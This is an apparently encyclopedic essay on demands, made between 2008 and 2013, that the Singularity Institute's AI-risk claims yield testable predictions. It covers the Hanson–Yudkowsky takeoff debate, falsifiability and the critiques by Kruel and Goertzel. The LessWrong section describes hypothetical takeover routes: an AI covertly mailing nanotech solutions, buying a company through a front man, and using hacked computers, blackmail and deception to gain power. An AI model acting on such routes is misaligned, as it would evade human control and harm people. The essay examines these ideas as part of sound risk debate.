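# Demands for testable predictions from the Singularity Institute, 2008–2013

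## What the institute claimed and what it means to test a claim

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small American nonprofit. From the early 2000s, its staff argued that machines more intelligent than people would probably destroy most of what people value unless their designers took extraordinary care. Nobody had built such a machine, and between 2008 and 2013 economists, AI researchers, donors and a charity evaluator asked, in various forms, what observations would count against the warning.

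Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI describes its first goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to what it called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for humans however capable it becomes. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, other people ran the organisation from 2004, among them Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011. Yudkowsky was a research fellow and supplied most of the arguments that critics took up.

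A fairly small circle of donors funded the institute. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. It also lists $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, though that total runs to 2026 and includes matching funds. These were large sums for the institute, whose entire 2009 budget was $541,080, according to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* by Karnofsky (2012), the co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

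Most of the argument took place on two blogs. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there at length on reasoning, morality and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog on the same subjects, which became a recruiting ground for the institute. Critics also posted on LessWrong. Karnofsky published his assessment only there because he believed everyone who would care about it would see it.

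When Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, the institute agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January and said it would concentrate on research from then on.

### Two groups of claims

The institute's most compact statement of its position is MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (May 2013), which presents the institute's strategy as a consequence of five theses about "purely factual questions". One thesis concerns takeoff, the course of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The other four concern goal systems, the parts of AIs that determine what outcomes they work towards.

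The takeoff claim depends on recursive self-improvement. A sufficiently smart AI improves its own algorithms, or buys or steals more computing time, and each gain makes it better at finding the next. MIRI's thesis about speed is that this process would reach "very high levels of intelligence" before the AI ran out of things it could do on a short timescale. The claim that takeoff would also be local, confined to one system or project, appears later, when MIRI concludes that a careful project needs a lead over its competitors and must finish before a sloppier one does. This advice makes most sense if the first project to succeed determines the outcome for everyone. Participants called a takeoff that is both fast and local "hard", or "FOOM", and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated its likelihood at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

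The goal-system claims build on one another. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind can be highly capable and have almost any set of preferences, including a preference for as many paperclips as possible. The thesis of convergent instrumental goals adds that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI with the goal of making paperclips needs matter and energy, and so does an AI with the goal of creating a galaxy of happy beings. Such an AI could be dangerous to people without being hostile to them, because they are made of usable material.

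The remaining two theses are about human values. The complexity thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that could output a full description of them would be long. Goals picked at random would therefore almost certainly fail to match them. The fragility thesis is that goals close to human values would still be far from good enough. MIRI compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody ninety per cent similar to the person wanted. Its other example is an alien species with nearly all human values but much less capacity for boredom, which might spend its resources replaying one peak experience over and over.

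MIRI drew two further conclusions from these theses. The first was that giving an AI a list of goals that sound good would end badly; an AI told to make people happy, for example, would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. The second was that a Friendly AI would be harder to build than an AI that merely takes off, because its goals would have to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications", while an AI that rewrote itself by trial and error might take off without preserving any particular goals.

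The institute's argument for catastrophe depends on both groups of claims. If the goal-system claims are true but takeoff is slow and spread over many projects, badly designed systems appear while people can still notice and correct the damage. If takeoff is hard but ordinary care is enough to produce decent goals, one project gains enormous power, but the result may still be tolerable. Karnofsky combined both groups in his summary of the institute's case, which was that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the whole range of human intellectual work) would be too powerful for humans to stop, so its goals would have to be right from the start. Evidence against one group of claims could therefore seriously weaken the conclusion even if the other group held up.

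### Falsifiability, auxiliary assumptions and Bayes' rule

Yudkowsky had already given readers a standard for judging such claims. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) tests a belief by what it leads its holder to expect and, better still, by what it rules out. Its example of failure is phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed caused fire. Believers could use phlogiston to explain any fire after the event, but not to make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky says that a belief that permits anything to happen "floats", and closes by advising readers to discard it. A critic who asked the institute what its theory prohibited was applying this standard. LessWrong's introductory page linked to the essay, and members reran it for discussion in June 2011, in the middle of the disputes described here.

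The philosopher Karl Popper proposed an earlier form of this rule. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and Popper used this to distinguish science from non-science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Einstein's general relativity as his model case. The theory implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which was highly improbable under the physics of the day, and Eddington's 1919 observations could have refuted it. Popper contrasted this with the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler, which he thought no conceivable human behaviour could contradict. Marxism had made real predictions, but when they failed, its followers added assumptions until the theory fitted the facts again. To prevent both problems, Popper demanded that a theory's defenders agree beforehand on which observations would refute it. He did not think that a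 theory which fails this standard must be false or worthless, and he accepted that unscientific ideas can be enlightening.

A claim can also be falsifiable without being testable in practice, which requires observations that people can make safely and in time to act on them. Edmond Halley's forecast that a comet would return in 1758 was falsifiable, but he died in 1742 and could not check it himself. The institute's claims about goal systems pose a worse problem than a long wait, because the most direct test would be to build a very powerful AI with carelessly chosen goals and observe the result.

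Even a clear observation seldom tests a single belief. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out around the start of the twentieth century that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. One of Yudkowsky's examples in the 2007 essay illustrates it. Someone drops a bowling ball from a roof and predicts a crash five seconds later. The prediction depends on both the strength of gravity and the height of the building, estimated at about 120 metres. If the crash comes after seven seconds, any sensible person will blame the estimate of the height rather than the strength of gravity.

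Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and proposed an eighth planet. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but they were wrong, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses these cases to show that no rule settles in advance which belief to give up. Both proposals could still be tested, because astronomers could look for a planet in the predicted place.

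The takeoff claim contains an auxiliary assumption of this kind in its first few words. Suppose that a program improves its own code for a year and then stalls. This counts against an intelligence explosion only if the program was "sufficiently smart" to start one, and a defender can always reply that it was not. For that reply to be credible, the defender would have to say how smart is sufficient, preferably before seeing how the next program performs.

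Most observations do not refute anything outright; they make a theory somewhat more or less believable. Bayes' rule states by how much. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the observation, and P(E|H) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence.

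Suppose someone puts the odds that the neighbours are back from holiday at 1 to 4, then sees a light in their window. When the neighbours are at home, a light is on nine evenings in ten. When they are away, a timer switches one on three evenings in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. A dark window would have had a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and would have lowered the odds to 1 to 28. If a light were on equally often whether the neighbours were at home or away, the ratio would be 1 and looking at the window would not change the odds.

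Under this rule, the rival hypothesis matters as much as the institute's own. If a believer in hard takeoff and a doubter both expect chess programs to keep improving, even impressive improvement is not evidence for either view. Useful evidence has to come from cases where they expect different outcomes.

### Four requests

Critics who demanded "testable predictions" or "evidence" made at least four different requests among them, and an answer to one often did not address the others.

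1. A refuting observation: what could happen that would show the claim to be false? The answer need not carry a date, and it may describe something that nobody can yet arrange.
2. A near-term prediction: what does the theory lead its holders to expect in the next few years that other people do not expect?
3. Evidence for the premises: what reason is there to accept each step of the argument, for example that self-improvement brings large returns?
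4. A record of success: what have the people making the claim got right, or achieved, that would justify trusting them on a question outsiders cannot check?

Halley could have named an observation that would refute his theory, but he could not have made a distinctive near-term prediction. A theory about what happens once machines can redesign themselves may likewise make no distinctive forecast for the next five years, yet rule out a good deal after machines gain that ability. A lack of near-term predictions therefore does not make a theory unfalsifiable. Naming an observation that would refute a claim shows only that the claim has content and does not make it more probable.

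The third request can succeed where the second fails, since premises often have consequences in familiar situations. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2013, when the announcement of the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposed stating theories of the intelligence explosion formally and relating them to historical experience, so that some could be ruled out. But every premise needs support. If an argument has five independent steps, each with a probability of 80 per cent, its conclusion has a probability of about 33 per cent, and strong evidence for one step can raise that to at most 41 per cent.

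A record of success is evidence about the person making an argument. It matters most to someone like a donor, who has to decide whether to fund work based on an argument too technical or speculative to judge directly. Karnofsky asked for this kind of evidence, suggesting that the institute test itself by producing commercially viable innovations or winning more impressive endorsements. In the same essay, he criticized the argument's "major unjustified assumptions" and a plan to stake everything on a theory without experiments. A profitable software product would have partly met his request for a record of success but done almost nothing to answer these other criticisms, because a hard takeoff is about as likely whether or not the people predicting it can run a business.

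## Robin Hanson's position: test a theory on familiar ground first

Hanson wanted evidence for the institute's premises from areas where people already know a lot. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his and Yudkowsky's posts from late 2008 and their comments on each other's posts. They agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

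Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 would have moved someone from Hanson's upper limit of 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) to Yudkowsky's lower limit of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9). Much of the debate was about where to look for such evidence.

### "Test Near, Apply Far"

Hanson stated his rule on 3 December 2008 in a short post called "Test Near, Apply Far". The post is about abstractions, by which he meant descriptions that drop some details to bring out others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, one can ignore its colour and look at its length and the weight of its head. People can invent such descriptions endlessly, so a new one is valuable only if it gives useful insight that others do not. People can check that most easily "nearby", where they know a lot. For distant matters, which Hanson called "the wrong place to try new things", they should rely on ideas that have already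 worked nearby.

One of his examples was prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Companies often asked him whether these markets could forecast distant topics. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on topics that allow many similar forecasts over a short time, and compare it with rival methods. Fifty markets on next quarter's sales would show within months whether traders forecast better than managers, while a market on the year 2050 would give a single result decades later.

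His other main example came from astronomy. Suppose someone explains the vast voids in the distant universe by proposing a new kind of matter that fills them. The theory fits the voids because its author designed it to. Hanson would ask where nearby one could find or make this matter, and would have little confidence in the theory until someone had tested it against local data.

The rule applies to the concepts in the argument, so it does not require anyone to date an intelligence explosion or build a dangerous machine. Yudkowsky's central concept was optimisation power, the ability of a process to hit very small targets in a large space of possibilities, and he applied it to natural selection, human thought and future AI. Hanson wanted the concept to prove useful first on questions with known answers. Yudkowsky did name outcomes that his theory ruled out, but they concerned the course of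 takeoff, which is far from familiar ground.

Hanson allowed untested ideas. He told one commenter that vetting is a matter of degree and that people should adjust their confidence in an idea to how well it has been vetted. In "Foom Debate, Again" (2013), he added that a new problem may need some new concepts, but that this doesn't justify largely ignoring the old ones. In a later essay, "Vet Abstractions", he called the failure to vet abstractions his main criticism of AI risk discussions. He suggested some ways to vet them, such as collecting examples and checking which abstract claims hold for them, or applying two related abstractions to the same case and comparing the results.

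### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson had started applying this approach three weeks before he stated the rule. In "Fund UberTool?", published on 12 November 2008, he asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists reviewing a business plan. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main gains to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The plan is a local takeoff with tools in place of an AI. Hanson noted that tools improve one another all the time, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

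The next day Hanson offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had seen before almost anyone that computer tools could help their makers build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team pursuing this for years. He never claimed that the team might take over the world, but Hanson thought that conditions for a takeoff of tools could hardly have been better. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had apparently not made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

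Hanson thought Engelbart lacked more than a few key insights. Even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference, he wrote, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He then asked why anyone should find it reasonable that a small AI project would take over the world if the UberTool plan was unreasonable.

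Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's tools affected too little of the work of making better tools. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but most of the labour of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and no software could rewire the brain that does this. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the labour by a factor of ten, a hoped-for 20 per cent gain would turn out to be 2 per cent.

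The gains also have to produce further gains. A compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, might optimise its own code and run 50 per cent faster, but it would be no better at optimising, so the improvement would happen only once. Engelbart's team also depended on the rest of the world for most of its technical progress. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky imagined a boost of 50 per cent that leads to another of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. Together they multiply output by about 1.67, far too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. He argued that the outcome could be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outside engineers' thinking.

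If Yudkowsky was right, believers and doubters alike should have expected Engelbart to fail, so the failure is hardly evidence for either side. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he worked this out with hindsight. But his explanation can be applied to new cases by looking at how much of the work of improvement the system does for itself. An AI project that gets its chips and most of its ideas from outsiders is in much the same position as Engelbart, and should not take off until that changes.

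The explanation does not refute Hanson's point about small insights. If better minds also depend on thousands of such insights, a project could automate all of its own research and still find fewer of them than everyone else combined.

### Could anyone have foreseen human intelligence?

In a comment on "Test Near, Apply Far", Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before it happened. Before humans, animals learned during their lives, but most of that knowledge was lost when they died. Natural selection accumulated improvements, but it took millions of years to produce a cat. An observer who trusted only generalisations from this record would have had little reason to expect a species that could invent writing and land on the Moon within a few thousand years.

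Hanson largely conceded the point. He replied that it was very hard to say what other evidence such observers would have had available, and that some of them "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". His rule can therefore fail when something truly new happens, as the institute was predicting.

This does not show that Yudkowsky's approach would have worked better. Two weeks earlier, he had made a similar argument about the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing in the previous nine billion years of stars and planets resembled it, he said, so only a detailed model of causes could have predicted what followed. But he did not claim he would have guessed it himself, and he wondered whether he would have expected the molecule to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

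Human intelligence is also a hand-picked case, because it is a break with the past that did happen. A fair comparison would include predicted breaks that never came. Hanson made a related point the next day in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", named after dot-com firms' sales forecasts, which ran flat and then shot upwards. He imagined a firm that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them either stagnate or explode. The firm tells investors that even a 0.1 per cent chance of explosive demand makes a million-dollar stake worthwhile. Hanson thought investors were right to be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models allow for such returns. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law prevents such growth. Hanson had made a narrower claim, that finding a model in which demand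 explodes tells us little about whether it will.

Some people had predicted the financial crisis then under way well enough to make money, and Yudkowsky's comment had also asked whether anyone could have done so by following Hanson's advice. Hanson's reply dealt only with human intelligence. Yudkowsky returned to the crisis the next day, remarking that people had defended financial models in which house prices could not fall by calling them industry standard. Many experts can use a model for years without testing it on the event that matters, such as a fall in house prices.

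### Several theories for the same past

Yudkowsky gave his longer answer on 4 December in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He said he tried, where possible, to use concepts that people could check against history. But past data usually fit more than one theory, and those theories can make different predictions about the future.

He used Moore's law as an example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades, and Yudkowsky suggested three ways to read this:

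- Computing power grows with the passage of time.
- Computing power grows with investment, but investment has had to grow even faster than computing power, so returns are diminishing.
- Computing power grows with the efforts of human researchers, who think at a fixed speed.

A chart of transistor counts cannot settle whether progress depends on time, money or human effort, because all three have increased together. These explanations lead to different outcomes if AIs running on the newest chips take over the research. Suppose that a doubling has been taking eighteen months and that budgets now stay level. If only time matters, every later doubling also takes eighteen months. If each doubling needs more than twice as much effort as the last, progress slows even though each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast. If each doubling needs a fixed amount of thinking, the next one takes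 nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The total of 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... never exceeds 36 months, so computing power would reach its physical limits within three years. Yudkowsky claimed only that progress ought to speed up if the researchers did, and did not commit himself to a particular curve.

His other example came from Hanson's own field. Endogenous growth theory treats rising productivity as something the economy itself produces, through research for instance, and not as something that arrives from outside. In an influential version, people create new ideas by combining old ones. If there are N ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

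N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

Ten ideas give 120 combinations, a hundred give 161,700 and a thousand give about 166 million. Nobody could explore them all, so in this model ideas never run short and growth depends on how many people are exploring.

Yudkowsky objected that the model uses the formula only to produce a very large number. Combining a thousand ideas in pairs gives 499,500 possibilities, which may also be more than anyone can explore. Data that fit the model therefore support only the assumption that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, not the account of where ideas come from. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to build an AI on that account would soon find it useless. This is a serious gap for forecasting AI, because an AI might change how ideas are found as well as how many researchers there are.

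Hanson asked whether he should conclude that growth economics was useless as a source of abstractions or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. He also singled out Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on genetic complexity or brain size, which Yudkowsky had offered as something people could check against history. If true, this would be a reason to expect that improving a mind keeps bringing benefits at least up to the human level. Hanson asked whether anyone had already reported this in the literature. If the result was new, it seemed to him "quite publishable", though it would need more analysis for a journal.

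Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had studied the question. He pointed out that the human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. He also did not think that evolving human brains from chimpanzee brains had taken a thousand times as much selection pressure as evolving chimpanzee brains in the first place. He considered this enough to support his argument. Hanson thought a factor of four was far from sufficient.

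The argument still lacks a measure of what the larger brain achieved. Yudkowsky credited it with a technological civilisation, an enormous gain from a fourfold increase in size. In 2011, after a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that the key human advantage was culture. Language, free hands and wide ranges let people pass on what they had learned, and culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough of this kind of support. If so, a modest change in the brain crossed a threshold, and most of the gain came from many people accumulating knowledge over many generations. Both accounts fit the difference between humans and chimpanzees but imply different things about what one AI could achieve alone, so Yudkowsky's best historical evidence was open to his own objection.

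Yudkowsky later went some way towards meeting Hanson's request. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he discussed how to interpret human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence. He also called for formal theories, in the form of curves for the return on investment in intelligence.

### Do Hanson's own models pass?

Hanson said that thousands of researchers had spent decades vetting the ideas he borrowed from growth economics. But they had vetted those ideas on economies run by humans, and Hanson had to add something to apply them to AI. When Yudkowsky asked for a vetted model of Moore's law with computers as researchers, Hanson cited his unpublished 1998 paper, which he called "early and crude". Yudkowsky read it and found no mention of minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take before it became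 unvetted, and whether Hanson could state his criterion.

Hanson replied that he had used the simplest standard model, in which productivity rises with practice. Economists normally begin with a single quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky answered that speed and numbers are not interchangeable, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. He argued that someone with chips a hundred times as fast could run either a hundred times as many researchers or the same researchers a hundred times as fast. They would choose whichever worked better, so the benefit must be at least as great as that of the extra speed. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat research labour this way.

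Hanson never said how much vetting is enough, which is consistent with his view that vetting is a matter of degree. But without a cut-off, it is easy to do what Yudkowsky feared and call a model unvetted because one dislikes its conclusion.

Hanson has continued to defend using economics here. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he called it "rather robust" because most economic theory describes idealised agents who always make the best possible move. This is a good reason to use economics to study how AIs would trade or compete for power, but a weaker reason to trust it on how quickly an AI could improve its own design.

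His long-range forecasts rest on much less data. Hanson counted perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly accelerated: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In 2008 he inferred that the next jump was perhaps overdue, would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 forecast, in which the jump comes sometime in the next few centuries and takes roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. No new jump had occurred in between, but four events leave a lot of room for different forecasts.

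When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half. Such a loose pattern cannot by itself justify a probability below 1 per cent for sudden dominance by one AI. For that he needed a further trend, which has only three data points. Each of the last three jumps had spread its gains more equally than the one before, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors.

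Underdetermination therefore weakens both positions, but it does not make them equally likely. When the past fits two theories equally well, people keep the odds they started with. Hanson based his on how few firms, inventions or species have ever outgrown everything around them. Yudkowsky thought these cases largely irrelevant because none involved a mind redesigning itself. Even if he was right, he needed positive evidence about such minds to justify giving his theory a high probability, and gaps in growth economics did not provide it.

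### Waiting for concrete signs

Hanson later applied the same preference for the familiar to when to work on AI safety. In September 2019 he gave an interview to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. According to the project's *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought it was too early to put much effort into reducing AI risk, because "concrete signatures" of problems would appear before it was too late. Most technologies fail often and on a small scale. Car crashes are local and kill few people at a time, so engineers can learn from them. Engineers do sometimes study accidents that have never happened, such as those at nuclear plants, but they start from a particular design and ask what would follow if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. Hanson did not think they could do this with an abstract description of a future AI.

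He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, used the same date to make the point about cars and international courts. In the interview he also worried that if people hear for decades that dangerous AI is about to arrive, they may ignore the warning when it is finally true. He still wanted some work on the subject to continue. He suggested that perhaps ten to a hundred people could think about it in general terms, and that someone could set up a system for tracking progress that would show when to start in earnest.

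This advice depended on Hanson's forecasts. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and that progress would come mostly in small steps, as in other fields. He agreed that early work made sense if takeoff would be sudden and local, because nobody could do much once it had begun. People therefore had no reason to wait for a warning if they agreed with Yudkowsky that there might not be one.

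Hanson also told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He suggested an experiment in which researchers build systems with different architectures, vary the effort spent filling in the details of each, and measure how much each factor affects performance. Finding a better architecture could put a team far ahead of the rest if it improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, but not if it improves performance by 10 per cent. Researchers can run this experiment on ordinary software, without building anything dangerous. It would also provide evidence on the question that the Engelbart case left open, whether better minds come from a few large insights or thousands of small ones.

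## Alexander Kruel and Ben Goertzel: show the evidence behind the probabilities

Unlike Hanson, Alexander Kruel had no rival theory to offer, and he was partly on the institute's side. He lived in Germany, posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and donated to the institute. By his own account, he had little formal education. In August 2010 he published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, asking how someone like him could tell a sound argument from a well-made story. The post drew more than 500 comments.

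Kruel could follow much of the reasoning, but the case for donating multiplied estimated probabilities by estimated stakes, and he could not find the data behind the estimates. He called it a castle in the air, in which the estimates were supported only by one another. He asked the institute's supporters whether they could back their estimates with anything besides "a coherent internal logic". He added that no third party had reviewed the arguments, yet people were donating considerable sums. He also wondered why others who knew these ideas, such as Hanson, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, were not using all their influence to warn people.

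In the comments he gave an example of the reasoning that worried him. An AI confined to a computer solves the open problems of nanotechnology and secretly mails the solutions to a researcher. The researcher founds a company, the AI buys its shares and installs a front man, and eventually the AI controls the technology. Kruel objected that every step depends on there being a superhuman AI in the first place, and the feasibility of such an AI is the point in dispute.

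Kruel separated logic from evidence too sharply. Halley's prediction of the comet's return was also a deduction, and people had good reason to believe it because Newton's mechanics had passed many tests. A deduction is as strong as its premises and the steps from them to the conclusion. Kruel needed a list of the institute's premises and the support for each.

### Answers from LessWrong

Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had found the Sequences unconvincing or had not read them. The Sequences are a long series of essays that set out most of Yudkowsky's views. He then asked Kruel to "pick a single point and point out where the existing argument fails". This is reasonable to ask of a critic who thinks a step is wrong, but Kruel was complaining that he could not find the steps set out in order, or the figures attached to them.

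Another reader made the complaint more exact by asking whether the institute's case was a long chain, with each link so nearly certain that the product of all the probabilities was also close to 1, or more like a web, which can lose a few strands and hold. Yudkowsky chose neither. He said that the positive arguments were short and only the rebuttals were long. The key claims, he said, were mostly "antipredictions", meaning forecasts that sound bold but amount only to not assuming a narrow outcome. For example, most possible artificial minds would not happen to run at human speed, and most would not happen to be Friendly.

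A supporter called Rain made a similar point about laptops, saying that matter arranged at random is far more likely to form useless clumps. But factories make millions of laptops, because engineers do not arrange matter at random. The share of possible minds that are Friendly is weak evidence about the minds people will build, unless ordinary design methods also fail to produce Friendly ones. Yudkowsky did say that most intuitive methods would fail, because the intuitions behind them are flawed. He may be right, but that is a claim about design methods, and counting possible minds cannot support it.

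Other replies concerned what counts as evidence. A commenter called wedrifid said that evidence includes more than experiments, that an experiment in this case might destroy the world, and that Kruel should check whether the reasoning was grounded in known physics. Nobody could fairly demand observations of superhuman minds that did not yet exist. Another supporter cited the human brain as proof that matter can be intelligent. This is good evidence that AI is possible, but it doesn't show how fast an AI would improve.

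Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, came closer to what Kruel wanted when Kruel asked how an AI on a computer could gain power without advanced nanotechnology. Shulman pointed out that criminals already made money anonymously online and controlled millions of hacked computers, that intelligence agencies paid, blackmailed and deceived people into doing things for them, and that software already directed the movements of some warehouse workers. These facts make one premise, that an AI on a computer could gain power, more believable without relying on any superhuman invention.

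Shulman also agreed that the argument lacked concise, exhaustive and accessible accounts. Kruel wrote more bluntly that an organisation asking for money should not leave its probability estimates hidden beneath thousands of posts and comments. Rain replied that Kruel seemed to want a brochure.

### "What would you accept as evidence?"

Kruel had doubted that any mind could exceed humans the way humans exceed chimpanzees. In the same thread, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, asked him, "What would you accept as evidence?" Gwern suggested the algorithms in Netflix's prediction contest, which found connections in data with too many dimensions for people to work with. Gwern also suggested a voice-recognition circuit designed by a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs. The circuit failed without some parts that were connected to nothing.

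Gwern's last example was chess. The program Rybka had a rating of 3265, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov at his peak and 2500 for a new grandmaster. Under the usual rating formula, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the ratings. Kasparov would expect about 88 per cent of the points against a new grandmaster, and Rybka about 92 per cent against Kasparov.

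Kruel said that Gwern had come much closer than earlier commenters to what he wanted. But he still could not judge whether these programs supported the idea of an AI that might threaten humanity, and he thought chess was too far removed from that. He wanted the institute to list its main propositions and attach references like these to each, so that people could see the earlier work by outsiders that supported it. Elsewhere he cited how badly computers played Go as a sign of how much remained unknown. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which should have weakened that doubt.

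Superhuman play at chess or Go is strong evidence against the possibility, raised by Kruel, that human ability is a ceiling. It is little evidence for a hard takeoff over a gradual one, since proponents of both expected it.

A commenter called soreff offered a model of how progress might run out. Suppose that each attempt at some task gets a random score from the same fixed range, and count how often an attempt beats all earlier ones. The expected number of records in n attempts is

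1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

which is about 7.5 for a thousand attempts and 14.4 for a million. A thousandfold increase in effort does not quite double the number of records. If the problems an AI must solve are like this, even a far more powerful AI might do little better than people. As a real case, soreff mentioned self-optimising compilers, whose gains run out even when the time saved pays for a more thorough second round. Gwern answered that a compiler has to produce a program that does the same thing as the original, which puts a hard limit on improvement. An AI redesigning its own methods would not face that particular limit, though it might face others.

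In the same thread, a commenter called Unknowns said that Yudkowsky had bet $1,000 that a superhuman AI built without attention to Friendliness would destroy the world. Shulman thought the terms were too vague. He asked whether any attention to safety would count, and whether "superhuman" meant smarter than unaided people or than people with enhancements. Unknowns replied that everyone would have to agree that the AI was more intelligent than any living human, and that a week was long enough to wait for the outcome. Yudkowsky had never objected to the week, so Unknowns assumed he accepted it.

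Yudkowsky had thus bet money on a prediction that could prove wrong. But Shulman noticed that an AI might be only slightly superhuman and need an immense amount of hardware. If such an AI ran harmlessly for a week, Yudkowsky would lose the bet but could still say that the AI had not been smart enough to start a takeoff.

### Goertzel and the missing argument

On 29 October 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI through the open-source project OpenCog, published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the futurist think tank IEET also carried. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008 and had given Goertzel the title of director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He wrote the essay after readers left many comments on his blog arguing that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness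 was essentially the same as killing everybody.

By the "Scary Idea" Goertzel meant that advanced AGI without a provably safe design was highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AGI could do so. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument that it probably would, so he assembled one himself from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
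- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping one.
- A hard takeoff would probably end badly for humans unless the AI had been provably Friendly from the start.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted these premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He doubted that values were fragile, because human values had changed a lot through history and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate its odds. He complained that people kept telling him why disaster was possible when he had asked why it was likely.

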